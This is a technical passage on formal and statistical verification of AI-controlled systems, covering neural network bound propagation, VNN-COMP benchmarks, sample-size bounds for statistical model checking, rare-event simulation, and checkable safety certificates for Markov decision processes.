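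Bound propagation carries bounds on the input through the network, one layer at a time. The simplest form uses intervals. Each neuron lies between 0 and 1, so their sum, the output, is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim that it is at most 1. The bound is loose because computing each interval separately loses the fact that the two neurons can never both be positive. Linear bound propagation bounds each neuron by a linear function of the input. Here max(0, x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and max(0, −x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so the output is at most 1 and the claim holds.

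When linear bounds are also too loose, the verifier uses branch and bound. It can split the input region, or split on a neuron by treating positive and non-positive sums as separate cases. In the example, splitting the inputs at 0 leaves only one active neuron in each half, so even plain intervals give the correct maximum of 1. In a large network, k undecided neurons can lead to 2^k cases, although good bounds often settle many of them at once. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the best tools now combine linear bound propagation on graphics cards with branch and bound.

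### MOSAIC and the growth of errors over time

Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, apply region bounds to a system that runs for several steps. Their algorithm, MOSAIC, works with boxes of states, such as a range of angles and speeds for a pendulum:

1. Split each box until the network provably takes the same action everywhere in each part.
2. For each part and each random outcome, calculate a box that contains every possible next state.
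3. Continue from the new boxes up to the horizon, and treat a box as failed if it contains even one failed state.
4. Calculate the highest failure probability of the resulting MDP, leaving open which part of its box the system is in.

The result is a sound upper bound for every starting state in a box. MOSAIC can make this bound more precise by splitting the starting boxes further and repeating the calculation.

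Bacci and Parker tested policies with three layers of 64 neurons on a pendulum, which has two state variables, and on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The only randomness was a 20% chance that the controller would carry out an action twice. Verifying the pendulum over a horizon of seven steps produced about 225,000 abstract states after refinement and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart and pole produced about 75,000 and took 30 minutes. The training episodes for these policies lasted up to 1,000 steps.

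Longer horizons are difficult because the boxes grow. Suppose each step rotates the set of possible angles and speeds by 45 degrees without changing its size. The smallest upright box around a rotated square has sides about 1.41 times as long. The next step then rotates the whole box, including corners the system can't reach. After seven steps, the sides are about 11 times their original length, and after twenty they are 1,024 times as long, although the true set hasn't grown.

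A larger box is more likely to touch a failed state and to contain states in which the network takes different actions. MOSAIC then has to split the box into more parts, and the worst-case scheduler may pick the most dangerous part at every step. Gross and Spieker mention later work by Bacci, Parker and others that uses polyhedra, which can fit tilted shapes more closely than boxes. One of these methods can show that a neural policy keeps a system inside a safe region indefinitely.

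### Finding and counting unsafe inputs

It is NP-complete to decide whether some input in a region makes a ReLU network give an unsafe output, if "unsafe" means that the output satisfies some linear inequalities. The problem is in NP because a hint can list which neurons are active for an unsafe input. Once this pattern is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear programme can determine whether an unsafe input with that pattern exists.

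The plant with stuck valves shows why the problem is also NP-hard. Let xᵢ be 1 if valve i is stuck and 0 if it is free. The plant is unsafe exactly when the earlier condition holds, "valve 1 or valve 2 is stuck, and valve 3 is free". The neuron max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) outputs 0 if valve 1 or valve 2 is stuck and 1 otherwise. The neuron max(0, x₃) outputs 0 if valve 3 is free and 1 otherwise. Both neurons therefore output 0 exactly when the plant is unsafe. A network can encode any condition of this form in the same way, with additional neurons to rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

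In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems built on this idea. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with a single hidden layer of c + 2v neurons, so even very shallow networks can contain the hard cases.

A network that acts unsafely in one of a billion possible situations may be acceptable, while one that acts unsafely in half of them is not. Counting the unsafe inputs would distinguish between these networks, but a search for a single unsafe input doesn't. The counting problem is #P-complete when each input variable is either 0 or 1.

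### When the world model is a network

Some learned world models make verification only slightly harder. If a network takes the state of one machine and lists the probabilities of its four possible conditions tomorrow, the verifier can query it in every state, just as it queries a policy. This method fails when the next state is an image, a text or a long list of variables, because there are too many possible next states for the network to list a probability for each.

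A common design for a neural world model takes the current state, an action and random noise as input, and produces one possible next state. Sampling a next state takes a single run of the network. The probability that the next state is unsafe is the share of noise values that produce an unsafe state. If the noise consists of n random bits that determine which valves stick, calculating this probability means counting how many of the 2^n settings are unsafe. A single step of such a model can therefore be as hard to analyse as the succinct models discussed earlier.

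Language models have a similar problem, even though they give a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability of that text. But the probability that the next report describes a gas leak is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that describe one. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of 20 tokens.

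Bound propagation can still give sound bounds if the noise has few dimensions. Suppose x in the two-neuron network is noise, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and an output above 0.7 is unsafe. The true probability of an unsafe output is 30%. If the verifier divides the range of x into four equal cells, it can only prove that this probability lies between 0 and 50%, because the outer two cells each contain both safe and unsafe values. With sixteen cells, the bounds are 25% and 37.5%. Dividing each of four noise variables into 100 intervals produces 100 million cells, and the verifier has to repeat the calculation for every region of states and every action.

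One VNN-COMP benchmark, cGAN, resembles part of a world model. Its networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Each contains a generator that turns a distance and four noise variables into a camera image of a vehicle, and a component that estimates the distance from that image. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs in small ranges. The noise values aren't assigned probabilities, so a proof gives a worst-case guarantee over those ranges but not the probability of an error.

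Another option is to replace the network with simpler formulas. In the benchmark LinearizeNN, tools must prove that the output of a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a stated margin of a linear formula in each region. A verifier could use this approach on a learned transition rule and then analyse the formulas and their margins instead of the network. Wide margins add to the error at each step, much as MOSAIC's boxes do.

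The benchmark LSNC-ReLU also includes learned dynamics. A ReLU network with 275 parameters approximates the motion of a drone in two dimensions, and the tools must prove that a neural controller keeps this simulated drone stable. The model contains no randomness.

### What the latest competition covered

VNN-COMP 2026 included 553 networks and 3,618 problems, and most of the problems had time limits of a few minutes or less. The table shows how much the benchmarks differ.

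| Benchmark | Parameters | Input variables | What the tools must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a simulated drone stable |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Advice to aircraft on avoiding collisions meets given rules |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | An image keeps its label if each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | An image keeps its label after small changes |
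| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | An image keeps its label after changes to one, several or all pixel values |

A neural network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. A small network may have more undecided neurons (those that could be either active or inactive) when every input pixel can change than a huge network has when only one can.

The tool α,β-CROWN won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. Second place in 2026 went to vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. In the main part of the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082, and the organisers found no errors in its results. NeuralSAT, which came second that year, had five results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

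Rounding can also make verification results unreliable. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, although the network runs with rounded numbers. When an output lies very close to the limit, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network in use.

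Training a network to be easy to verify helps, but some checks still take a long time. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make their robustness provable. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. The table compares two of these networks, which he trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255.

| Network | Correct on unchanged images | Proved correct under all allowed changes | Unfinished |
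|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wider | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |

The wider network could be more robust, but the verifier ran out of time on too many images to tell. This is a problem for davidad's hypothesis, which relies on training policies so that the check succeeds, because making a network more capable can make its safety harder to establish even when the developer trains it to be easier to verify.

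### From one property to a closed loop

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single run of a network on a limited set of inputs. In a closed loop, the policy's action changes the world and therefore the next input, so a guarantee has to cover every state the loop can reach. The MetaRoom benchmark shows how small a verified region can be. Some of its problems involve checking whether a network still recognises an object after the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. A robot crossing a room would leave this region almost at once.

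A verifier could copy the network once for each time step and analyse all the copies as one large network. For a policy with 300 neurons, such as those in ACAS Xu, 100 steps give 30,000 neurons, not counting the world model. If each step has two possible random outcomes, there are about 10^30 sequences of outcomes. Working through the steps one at a time avoids the large network, but errors build up from step to step, as they do in MOSAIC.

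The property may also be too weak. Proving that a network labels a stop sign correctly does not prove that the car brakes in time, and it does not give the probability that an unusual sign will appear.

Some one-step properties cover the whole future, such as the property that a system inside a safe region is always still inside it one step later. The benchmark cersyve checks such properties for networks that combine the policy, the dynamics and a description of the region. These networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and the systems have two to six state variables.

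## Sampling and statistical estimates

Statistical model checking estimates the failure probability from simulated runs. The program needs to store only the current state of the current run, so it can handle the forty-machine site. It can also handle a neural world model that produces only samples of the next state.

### How many runs an estimate needs

The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the policy and every open choice.
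2. Simulate N independent runs up to the horizon and count those that enter an unsafe state.
3. Divide the count by N, and state an interval around the result together with a confidence level.

Hoeffding's inequality links the width of the interval to the number of runs. If p is the true failure probability and p̂ is the observed share of failures, then

Pr( |p̂ − p| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 · e^(−2Nε²).

To keep this chance of error at or below δ, the user needs

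N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Estimating the probability to within one percentage point (ε = 0.01) at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) therefore takes 18,445 runs, whatever the number of states. A 100-day run of the forty-machine site takes 4,000 updates, one for each machine each day, so the estimate takes about 74 million updates, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Extra confidence adds few runs, but extra precision adds a great many:

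| Error ε | Confidence | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 18,445 |
| 0.01 | 99.9999% | 72,544 |
| 0.001 | 95% | 1.8 million |
| 0.00001 | 95% | 18 billion |

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any quantity with a known range, whereas the Clopper–Pearson interval makes use of the fact that a run either fails or doesn't. The interval excludes a value of p only if, under that value, the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one, or of a count at least as low, would be below δ/2. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate that this interval needs at most 9,701 runs for the same precision and confidence, 47% fewer than Hoeffding's inequality.

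### When the stated confidence is wrong

Many textbooks teach a simpler interval, which assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve. If none of 1,000 runs fails, this interval runs from 0% to 0%. When the true failure probability is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of seeing no failures and getting this wrong interval, although the interval is supposed to be wrong only 5% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval for the same data goes up to 0.37%.

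Budde and colleagues examined the default methods of the statistical model checkers they knew of. Eight tools could estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, and five of them used a method whose confidence level holds for every true probability. Ten tools could keep simulating until they reached a chosen precision, but only two did so correctly. A common mistake is to recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. The interval is narrowest when few failures have appeared, so the simulation tends to stop when the estimate is too low.

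Averages, such as the expected loss from accidents, are harder to estimate reliably. Suppose a run causes a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a thousand and no loss otherwise, so the average loss is 1. In 61% of samples of 500 runs, the loss never occurs, and the textbook confidence interval is zero to zero. On a small model of this kind, Budde and colleagues found that 95% confidence intervals contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

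Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which bounds the whole distribution of losses, not just its average. On 44 benchmark questions, it gave intervals 1.72 times narrower on average than Hoeffding's inequality. Both methods require the largest possible loss to be known in advance. Without it, Budde and colleagues can in practice offer only a lower bound on the average loss, which can't show that a system is safe.

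### The cost of ruling out rare failures

If a failure has probability p, the chance that N independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. Once this chance falls below 5%, a record without failures shows, at 95% confidence, that the true probability is below p. The number of runs needed is about 3/p:

| Bound on the failure probability | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | 29,956 |
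| One in a million | 3.0 million |
| One in a billion | 3.0 billion |

*SMC-ES* (2026) designs control policies automatically and relies on a guarantee of this form. Its checking algorithm either returns example failures or establishes, with the chosen confidence, that the failure probability is at most ε.

A system can meet the requirement and still fail such a test. If the threshold is one in ten thousand and the true probability is half that, 29,956 runs will include at least one failure 78% of the time. The developer might respond by repeating the test until the system passes, but even a system exactly at the threshold has a 5% chance of passing each test, and so a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty. The confidence level is valid only if the developer sets the number of runs in advance or uses a method designed for checking the data repeatedly.

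### Making rare failures more frequent

Importance sampling simulates an altered model in which failures are more common, then corrects for the alteration. Suppose a site has six emergency pumps, each with an independent 1% chance of failing when needed. The site becomes unsafe if all six fail, which has a probability of 10^−12. Plain simulation would need about a trillion runs to produce this outcome once.

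In the altered model, each pump fails with probability 50%, so all six fail in about one run out of 64. Each of these runs gets a weight of (0.01/0.5)^6, or 6.4 × 10^−11, which is the ratio of its probability in the original model to its probability in the altered one. Averaging the weights over all runs, with zero for runs that don't fail, estimates the original failure probability of 10^−12. With 10,000 runs, the typical error is about 8% of the true value.

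The stated error can be badly wrong if the altered model makes the wrong failures common. Suppose a power surge can also stop all six pumps and has a probability of one in a billion per run, but the engineer forgot to make surges more frequent in the altered model. The true failure probability is then about a thousand times higher. But 10,000 runs will almost certainly contain no surge, so the program still reports 10^−12 with an error of 8%. This is the same problem as with the rare large loss, because a surge would add a failed run with an enormous weight.

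A proven limit on the weights can restore the guarantee. If no failed run in the example without surges can have a weight above 6.4 × 10^−11, Hoeffding's inequality scaled to that range shows with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 2 × 10^−12. With surges, a failed run can have a weight of about 60, which makes the bound useless. Finding a good limit requires knowing every way a run can fail, which is much of what the verifier was supposed to find out.

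Importance splitting breaks a rare event into more likely stages without changing the probabilities in the model. For a site that becomes unsafe with six machines out of service, the stages might be two, four and six machines out. The program simulates 10,000 runs, saves the states in which two machines are out, starts 10,000 new runs from those states, and repeats this at four. If 1% of the runs at each stage reach the target number, the estimate is 0.01³, or one in a million, after 30,000 partial runs. About 100 runs reach the target at each stage, which suggests a combined error of about 17%.

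This calculation assumes that the saved states are representative. If a flooded control room causes one in a thousand of the cases with two machines out, and the other four machines are then certain to fail, the true probability is about eleven in a million. But about 90% of the time, none of the 100 saved states involves a flood, and the program reports one in a million.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) notes that statistical model checkers have adopted both techniques and the cross-entropy method, which learns how to alter the model for importance sampling. Budde and colleagues leave extending their guarantees to rare-event simulation for future work.

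### Searching for the worst choices

The first step of the basic procedure fixes every open choice, but a guarantee has to hold for the worst scheduler. Making the choices at random can greatly underestimate the probability of failure under that scheduler. If the operators pick normal or heavy load on each of 20 days, and only one of the roughly one million possible sequences leads to a failure, the worst scheduler causes a failure in every run, while random choices cause one about once in a million runs.

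One approach draws many schedulers at random, simulates each and keeps the worst result. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, point out that this comes close to the true maximum only if near-worst schedulers are common, and that it gives only a one-sided bound. It can show that some scheduler violates the requirement, but not that all schedulers satisfy it.

Another approach uses the samples to build a model. The program simulates each action many times, calculates an interval for each transition probability, and solves the resulting interval MDP. If every interval contains the true probability, the result holds for every scheduler. This method is useful when the verifier can sample a world model but not read its probabilities, as with many neural simulators.

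However, the method has to store the transitions, so it loses the main advantage of plain sampling. It also needs more samples, because all the intervals have to be correct at once. With 10,000 transitions and an overall confidence of 95%, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 64,500 samples of each action for a precision of 0.01, compared with 18,445 for a single interval. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that methods of this type often solve models with tens of thousands of transitions, but the fifteen-machine site has 1.1 billion states.

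Their own improvements reduced the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. Part of the reduction comes from tighter confidence intervals, including Clopper–Pearson, and part from using the structure of the model. If an action has only two possible results, one estimate gives both probabilities. If a scheduler can move freely among a group of states, the probabilities inside the group do not affect the maximum, so the program does not need to estimate them.

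In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in most earlier methods. These methods collect samples, calculate intervals, and collect more samples if the answer is too imprecise, but they allow an error probability of δ in every round. Each round adds another chance of error, so the total probability of error can exceed δ.

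A confidence sequence avoids this because, with probability at least 1 − δ, all of its intervals, one for each number of samples, contain the true value. One version gives every candidate value q of a transition probability a score that starts at 1. After each sample, the program takes the probability of the observed result under its estimate from the earlier samples, divides it by the result's probability under q, and multiplies the score by this ratio. If q is the true value, the score stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. At 95% confidence, the program can therefore check the scores after every sample and discard any q whose score exceeds 20.

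With these sequences and a better way of combining sampling with value iteration, their tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. This helps greatly when samples are hard to obtain, but it does not overcome the state-space explosion. If the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of states, adding three machines more than cancels the saving.

### Runs without a time limit

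With a horizon of 100 days, the program stops each run after 100 days. Without a horizon, it can stop a safe run only after establishing that the run can never fail. In general, this may require recording every state visited, and that record can grow as large as the model.

Samples also can't show that a very unlikely transition is impossible. Kueffner and colleagues give the example of tossing a coin until it lands on heads. The probability of eventually seeing heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, but no finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. Similarly, a machine that runs forever with a daily failure probability of 10^−30 is certain to fail eventually, but no feasible simulation would reveal this.

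The verifier needs to know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for any possible transition. An engineer can often read this from a model written as rules, but usually not from a neural simulator. Even with this information, general bounds on how long to simulate can be too large to be practical. For the average cost in a chain of five states with a smallest transition probability of 0.05, the bound that Budde and colleagues derive exceeds 500 million steps.

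### Provable probabilistic safety

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes statistical guarantees as the standard for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls physical equipment such as cars and robots. The paper argues that proving such systems safe in every situation is impractical, and that developers should instead prove that the failure rate is below a threshold, then keep lowering the threshold as the system improves.

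The proposal relies on an implicit model, which generates scenarios without assigning them explicit probabilities. A developer could train one on traffic recordings. The proposal avoids explicit models, which require someone to specify the transitions or the range of possible disturbances, on the grounds that no one can do this accurately for a busy street. If the assumptions are too narrow, the model omits dangerous cases, and if they are wide enough to cover everything, the bound becomes too loose to use.

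The earlier examples support the second half of this objection. Coarse grids, for instance, gave loose bounds for the dust filter. But the objection does not favour learned generators over hand-written models, because statistical model checkers already simulate compact hand-written models without listing their states. He et al. also describe PRISM as a tool that samples scenarios, which is true only of its statistical mode. Its other engines need the probabilities, so they cannot be used on a purely implicit model.

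They divide the possible error into three parts: the statistical error of the simulation, the difference between the simulated and the real AI system, and the difference between the simulated and the real environment. They suggest ways to measure and reduce the last two but have no general method for bounding them. If the world model is accurate, only the statistical error remains, and the earlier arithmetic applies. He and colleagues cite a target of 10^−4 failures per item for robots that handle objects. Checking this target takes about 30,000 simulated items without a failure. Their target for aircraft, 10^−9 per flight hour, takes 3 billion simulated hours without a failure. They suggest importance sampling and splitting to reduce the number of simulations, which again risks overlooking routes to failure. They also recommend treating some human behaviour as adversarial, but sampling alone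 doesn't find the worst behaviour.

The most useful part of the proposal combines proof with sampling. The verifier proves that a large set of ordinary scenarios is safe, then samples only from the rest. If at most 0.1% of scenarios lie outside the proven set, showing that fewer than one in a thousand of those fail is enough to show that the overall failure probability is below one in a million. That takes 2,995 runs without a failure instead of 3 million. The generator may still have to produce millions of scenarios to find enough outside the set, but the verifier can avoid fully simulating the others if it can recognise them at the start. The saving depends on how much of the scenario space the proof covers.

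### Estimating rare outputs from inside a network

Some failures are too rare to sample and have no known cause that an engineer could make more frequent. For example, a language model might give a dangerous answer to only a few strange prompts. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, studies whether researchers can estimate the probability of such outputs from a network's internal workings. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested two approaches on small language models.

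The first method, activation extrapolation, runs the network on ordinary inputs and records the internal scores that determine its output. It fits a probability distribution to these scores and uses it to calculate the probability of scores that would produce the rare output. For example, if a score follows a bell curve and the rare output requires a score five standard deviations above the mean, the estimate is about one in 3.5 million. A thousand inputs are enough to fit the curve, even if none comes close to producing the rare output.

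The second approach uses importance sampling and searches for inputs that lead to the rare output. It gave better estimates than extrapolation, and both did better than plain sampling. Neither gives a sound bound. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that pushes the score far beyond the fitted curve, the true probability is at least 35 times the estimate, but a thousand ordinary inputs would probably include no such prompt.

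## Certificates: results that are cheaper to check than to find

Anyone who relies on a bound from a model checker normally has to trust the whole program that computed it, including its shortcuts and rounding. A certificate is a mathematical object whose validity implies the bound, and a separate program can check it without repeating the search that found it. The search can use any method, even guessing, because a wrong result fails the check. Users then have to trust only this second program, called the trusted checker.

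Branch and bound divides the work in a similar way, but the trusted code must run throughout the search. With a certificate, a developer could search for months on a large computer and then send the result to a regulator, who checks it on a different computer.

### One number per state

For a finite MDP, a certificate for an upper bound gives each state s a number x(s) between 0 and 1 that meets two conditions:

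- If s is unsafe, x(s) = 1.
- If s is safe, then for every action a, x(s) ≥ sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

The second condition means that, at every state s, x(s) is at least the expected value of x at the next state. If both conditions hold, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s is at most x(s) under every scheduler. To prove this, let pₖ(s) be the highest probability, over all schedulers, of reaching an unsafe state from s within k steps.

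1. With no steps left, p₀(s) is 1 for unsafe states and 0 for safe ones, so it is at most x(s).
2. Suppose pₖ is at most x in every state. From a safe state s, pₖ₊₁(s) is the maximum over actions of the sum of P(s, a, s′) · pₖ(s′). Replacing pₖ by x can only increase this sum, and the second condition keeps the result at or below x(s).
3. So pₖ(s) is at most x(s) for every k. A run that reaches an unsafe state does so after finitely many steps, so the probability of ever reaching one is the limit of pₖ(s), which is also at most x(s).

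Take the earlier machine that degrades with probability 0.1 a day and, once degraded, fails with probability 0.2 under normal load and 0.5 under heavy load. Suppose someone proposes 0.4 for a working machine, 0.7 for a degraded one, 1 for a failed one and 0 for a retired one. The checker has to confirm three inequalities:

- Working: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.39, which is at most 0.4.
- Degraded, normal load: 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52, which is at most 0.7.
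- Degraded, heavy load: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is at most 0.7.

A working machine therefore fails with probability at most 40%. The true maximum is 1/3, but the certificate's numbers don't need to be exact as long as they satisfy all the inequalities. Raising the number for a working machine to 0.5 without changing the others breaks the third inequality, even though 0.5 is still a correct upper bound.

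Checking a result can take far less work than finding it. For the machine with one-second steps, interval iteration needed about 7.3 million rounds to bring its two bounds close together, while checking the certificate x(working) = 0.5 takes one inequality.

If the requirement has a time limit, the number may also depend on the time left. For the machine that fails with probability 0.003 a day under heavy load, the formula 0.003k, where k is the number of days left, is a valid certificate. It gives the 30% bound for 100 days.

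A certificate can also cover many policies at once. If the AI's choices are still open, the checker can list the actions in each state that satisfy the second condition. Any policy that uses only these actions stays within the bound, even if it switches between them while the system is running. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to models in which an opponent controls some of the moves, and demonstrates it with a proof-of-concept tool.

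### Why lower bounds need a ranking

A verifier needs a lower bound to prove that a system violates its requirement. Reversing the inequality, so that x(s) is at most the expected next value, is not enough. A retired machine stays retired forever, so its expected next value equals its current value, and a value of 1 passes the test. The certificate would wrongly show that a machine that can never fail is certain to fail. Such a loop can also make an upper bound higher than necessary, but the bound is still correct.

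Chatterjee and colleagues close this gap with a ranking function, which gives each state a whole number or infinity. Unsafe states have rank 0. Any other state may have a finite rank only if, under every action, at least one possible next state has a lower rank. The checker then accepts a positive x(s) only where the rank is finite.

In the example, a failed machine has rank 0, a degraded one rank 1 and a working one rank 2. A retired machine can never fail, so its rank is infinite and its value must be 0. With these ranks, the values 0.15 for working and 0.3 for degraded prove that a working machine eventually fails with probability at least 15%, whatever the load.

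The ranking works because a run from any state of finite rank has some minimum chance of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. So, with probability 1, a run either reaches an unsafe state or eventually stays among states of infinite rank, where x is 0. Since the expected value of x never falls during a run, its starting value can't exceed the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

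One harmful scheduler is enough to show that a system breaks its requirement. The certificate then only has to rank states along actions that do not lower x in expectation, and the checker can compute these actions from x.

### Farkas certificates

An older kind of certificate comes from linear programming. Farkas' lemma implies that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted combination of them gives a contradiction. The weights therefore prove that no solution exists. Funke, Jantsch and Baier (2019), in *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints*, use the lemma to certify both upper and lower bounds in MDPs.

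A certificate for an upper bound on the probability of failure under every scheduler again has one number per state. A certificate that some scheduler causes failure with at least a given probability has one number for each pair of state and action. Each number can be read as the expected number of times the system takes that action in that state. For a machine that starts in working order, the certificate might list 6 days working, 0.6 days degraded under heavy load and none degraded under normal load.

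The checker confirms that, on average, the machine doesn't leave any state more often than it enters it. The machine leaves the working state 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 times and enters it 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.3 times, counting the start and the returns after repairs. It enters the degraded state 0.6 times and leaves it 0.6 times. The average number of failures is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so some scheduler causes a failure with probability at least 30%.

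The table compares the two kinds of certificate.

| Claim about the failure probability | Fixed-point certificate | Farkas certificate |
|---|---|---|
| At most p under every scheduler | One number per state | One number per state |
| At least p under every scheduler | One number and one rank per state | One number per state |
| At least p under some scheduler | One number and one rank per state | One number per state and action |
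| At most p under some scheduler | One number per state | One number per state and action |

Farkas certificates need no ranks because Funke and colleagues assume that every run eventually reaches either the target or a failure state from which the target can't be reached. If a scheduler can keep the system running forever without reaching either, a program must first merge the states where this can happen, and the user must trust that program too.

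A Farkas certificate for a lower bound also helps explain the result. An engineer can use it to find a part of the model that is enough on its own to produce the stated probability, such as the few machines responsible for most of the risk. Finding the smallest such part is NP-complete, even for Markov chains without cycles. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends both the certificates and the explanations to several requirements at once, including requirements about the order of events.

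### What certification costs in practice

Chatterjee and colleagues added fixed-point certificates to Storm and wrote a separate checker that calculates with exact fractions. They proved the checking method correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and generated the checker's code from that proof.

In exact arithmetic, every upper bound that interval iteration computes is a valid certificate. In the tests, the standard version with rounded numbers produced many invalid ones, because rounding had pushed some values slightly below the expected next value. Always rounding in the safe direction helped, as did mixing each new value with the old one so that the values move more gradually and leave some slack.

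The tests covered 447 problems, and each run had four processor cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and 15 minutes. Exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration together certified 396 of the problems.

| Task | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Producing certificates with exact policy iteration | Usually at most twice the time without certificates |
| Producing certificates with interval iteration | Typically 1.5 to 4 times the time without certificates |
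| Adding the separate check to exact policy iteration | Roughly doubles the time of a run that already produces a certificate, with more runs out of time or memory |
| Separate check, up to 100,000 states | A few seconds |
| Separate check, up to a million states | Usually under 30 seconds |

Producing certificates for models with more than ten million states usually exceeded the time limit. The checker spent much of its time reading files, which better software could speed up. But for these models, certification mainly makes the answer more trustworthy. It saves little time, since someone still has to do the original calculation.

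Failed checks have already led Chatterjee and colleagues to bugs in their own additions to Storm. However, the checker works from a list of states that Storm generates by expanding the succinct model, and the large piece of code that does this is still unverified. If Storm left out a transition, the checker could accept a valid certificate for the wrong model.

### How short a certificate can be

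A certificate with one number per state grows as large as the state space. For the forty-machine site, it would take up the 9.7 trillion terabytes calculated earlier, and the checker would have to read all of it. Such a certificate lets the checker skip the repeated rounds of calculation, but it doesn't avoid state-space explosion.

A certificate written as a formula can be much shorter. Suppose the site is unsafe as soon as any of its 40 machines fails, and each machine fails with probability at most one in 100,000 a day, whatever the others do. The chance of a failure on any day is then at most 40 × 0.00001 = 0.0004. With k days left, the formula 0.0004k bounds the chance of a failure, which is at most 4% over 100 days. The checker needs only the 40 failure rates, however many states the site has.

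Probably no certificate format can be both short and quick to check for every model. Suppose every succinct MDP that meets its requirement had a certificate of polynomial length that a computer could check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a succinct MDP meets its requirement would then be in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have such certificates. With open choices and no time limit, this problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every problem in EXPTIME would also be in NP and the two classes would be equal. No one has ruled this out, but few complexity theorists believe it. The argument applies equally to certificates in the form of formulas, neural networks and written proofs.

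Looser bounds don't avoid the difficulty. In the model that imitates a computer, the failure probability is either 0 or 1. If a short certificate could always prove an upper bound of 50% when the true value is 0, every problem in PSPACE would be in NP.

Even the plant with stuck valves has this problem. Proving that none of its 2^n settings is unsafe means proving that a logical formula has no solution. Couillard, Czerner and colleagues note in *Making IP = PSPACE Practical* (2023) that such proofs must sometimes be exponentially long unless NP equals coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. They add that proofs for difficult formulas can run to petabytes in practice.

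These results concern the worst case, and a particular site may well have a short certificate, as the 4% example does.

### Interactive proofs

A verifier can check more claims by asking questions than by only reading a document. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that works in polynomial time and chooses its questions at random. An honest prover always succeeds if the claim is true, and any prover has only a tiny probability of succeeding if it is false. The problems with such proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

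The valve example shows how this can work. Writing 1 for a stuck valve and 0 for a free one turns the condition "valve 1 or valve 2 is stuck, and valve 3 is free" into the polynomial

g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 − x₃),

which is 1 for unsafe settings and 0 for safe ones. The prover claims that the eight values of g add up to 3, and the verifier checks this without adding them up:

1. The prover adds up g over both values of x₂ and x₃, leaves x₁ open, and sends the result, x₁ + 1. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed. It then picks a random number for x₁, say 5, which gives 6.
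2. The prover now has to show that the values with x₁ = 5 add up to 6. It leaves x₂ open and sends 5 − 4x₂. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 5 + 1 = 6. The verifier picks 7 for x₂, which gives −23.
3. The prover leaves x₃ open and sends −23(1 − x₃). Putting in 0 and 1 gives −23 + 0, as required. The verifier picks 2 for x₃, which gives 23.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 7, 2) itself, also gets 23, and accepts.

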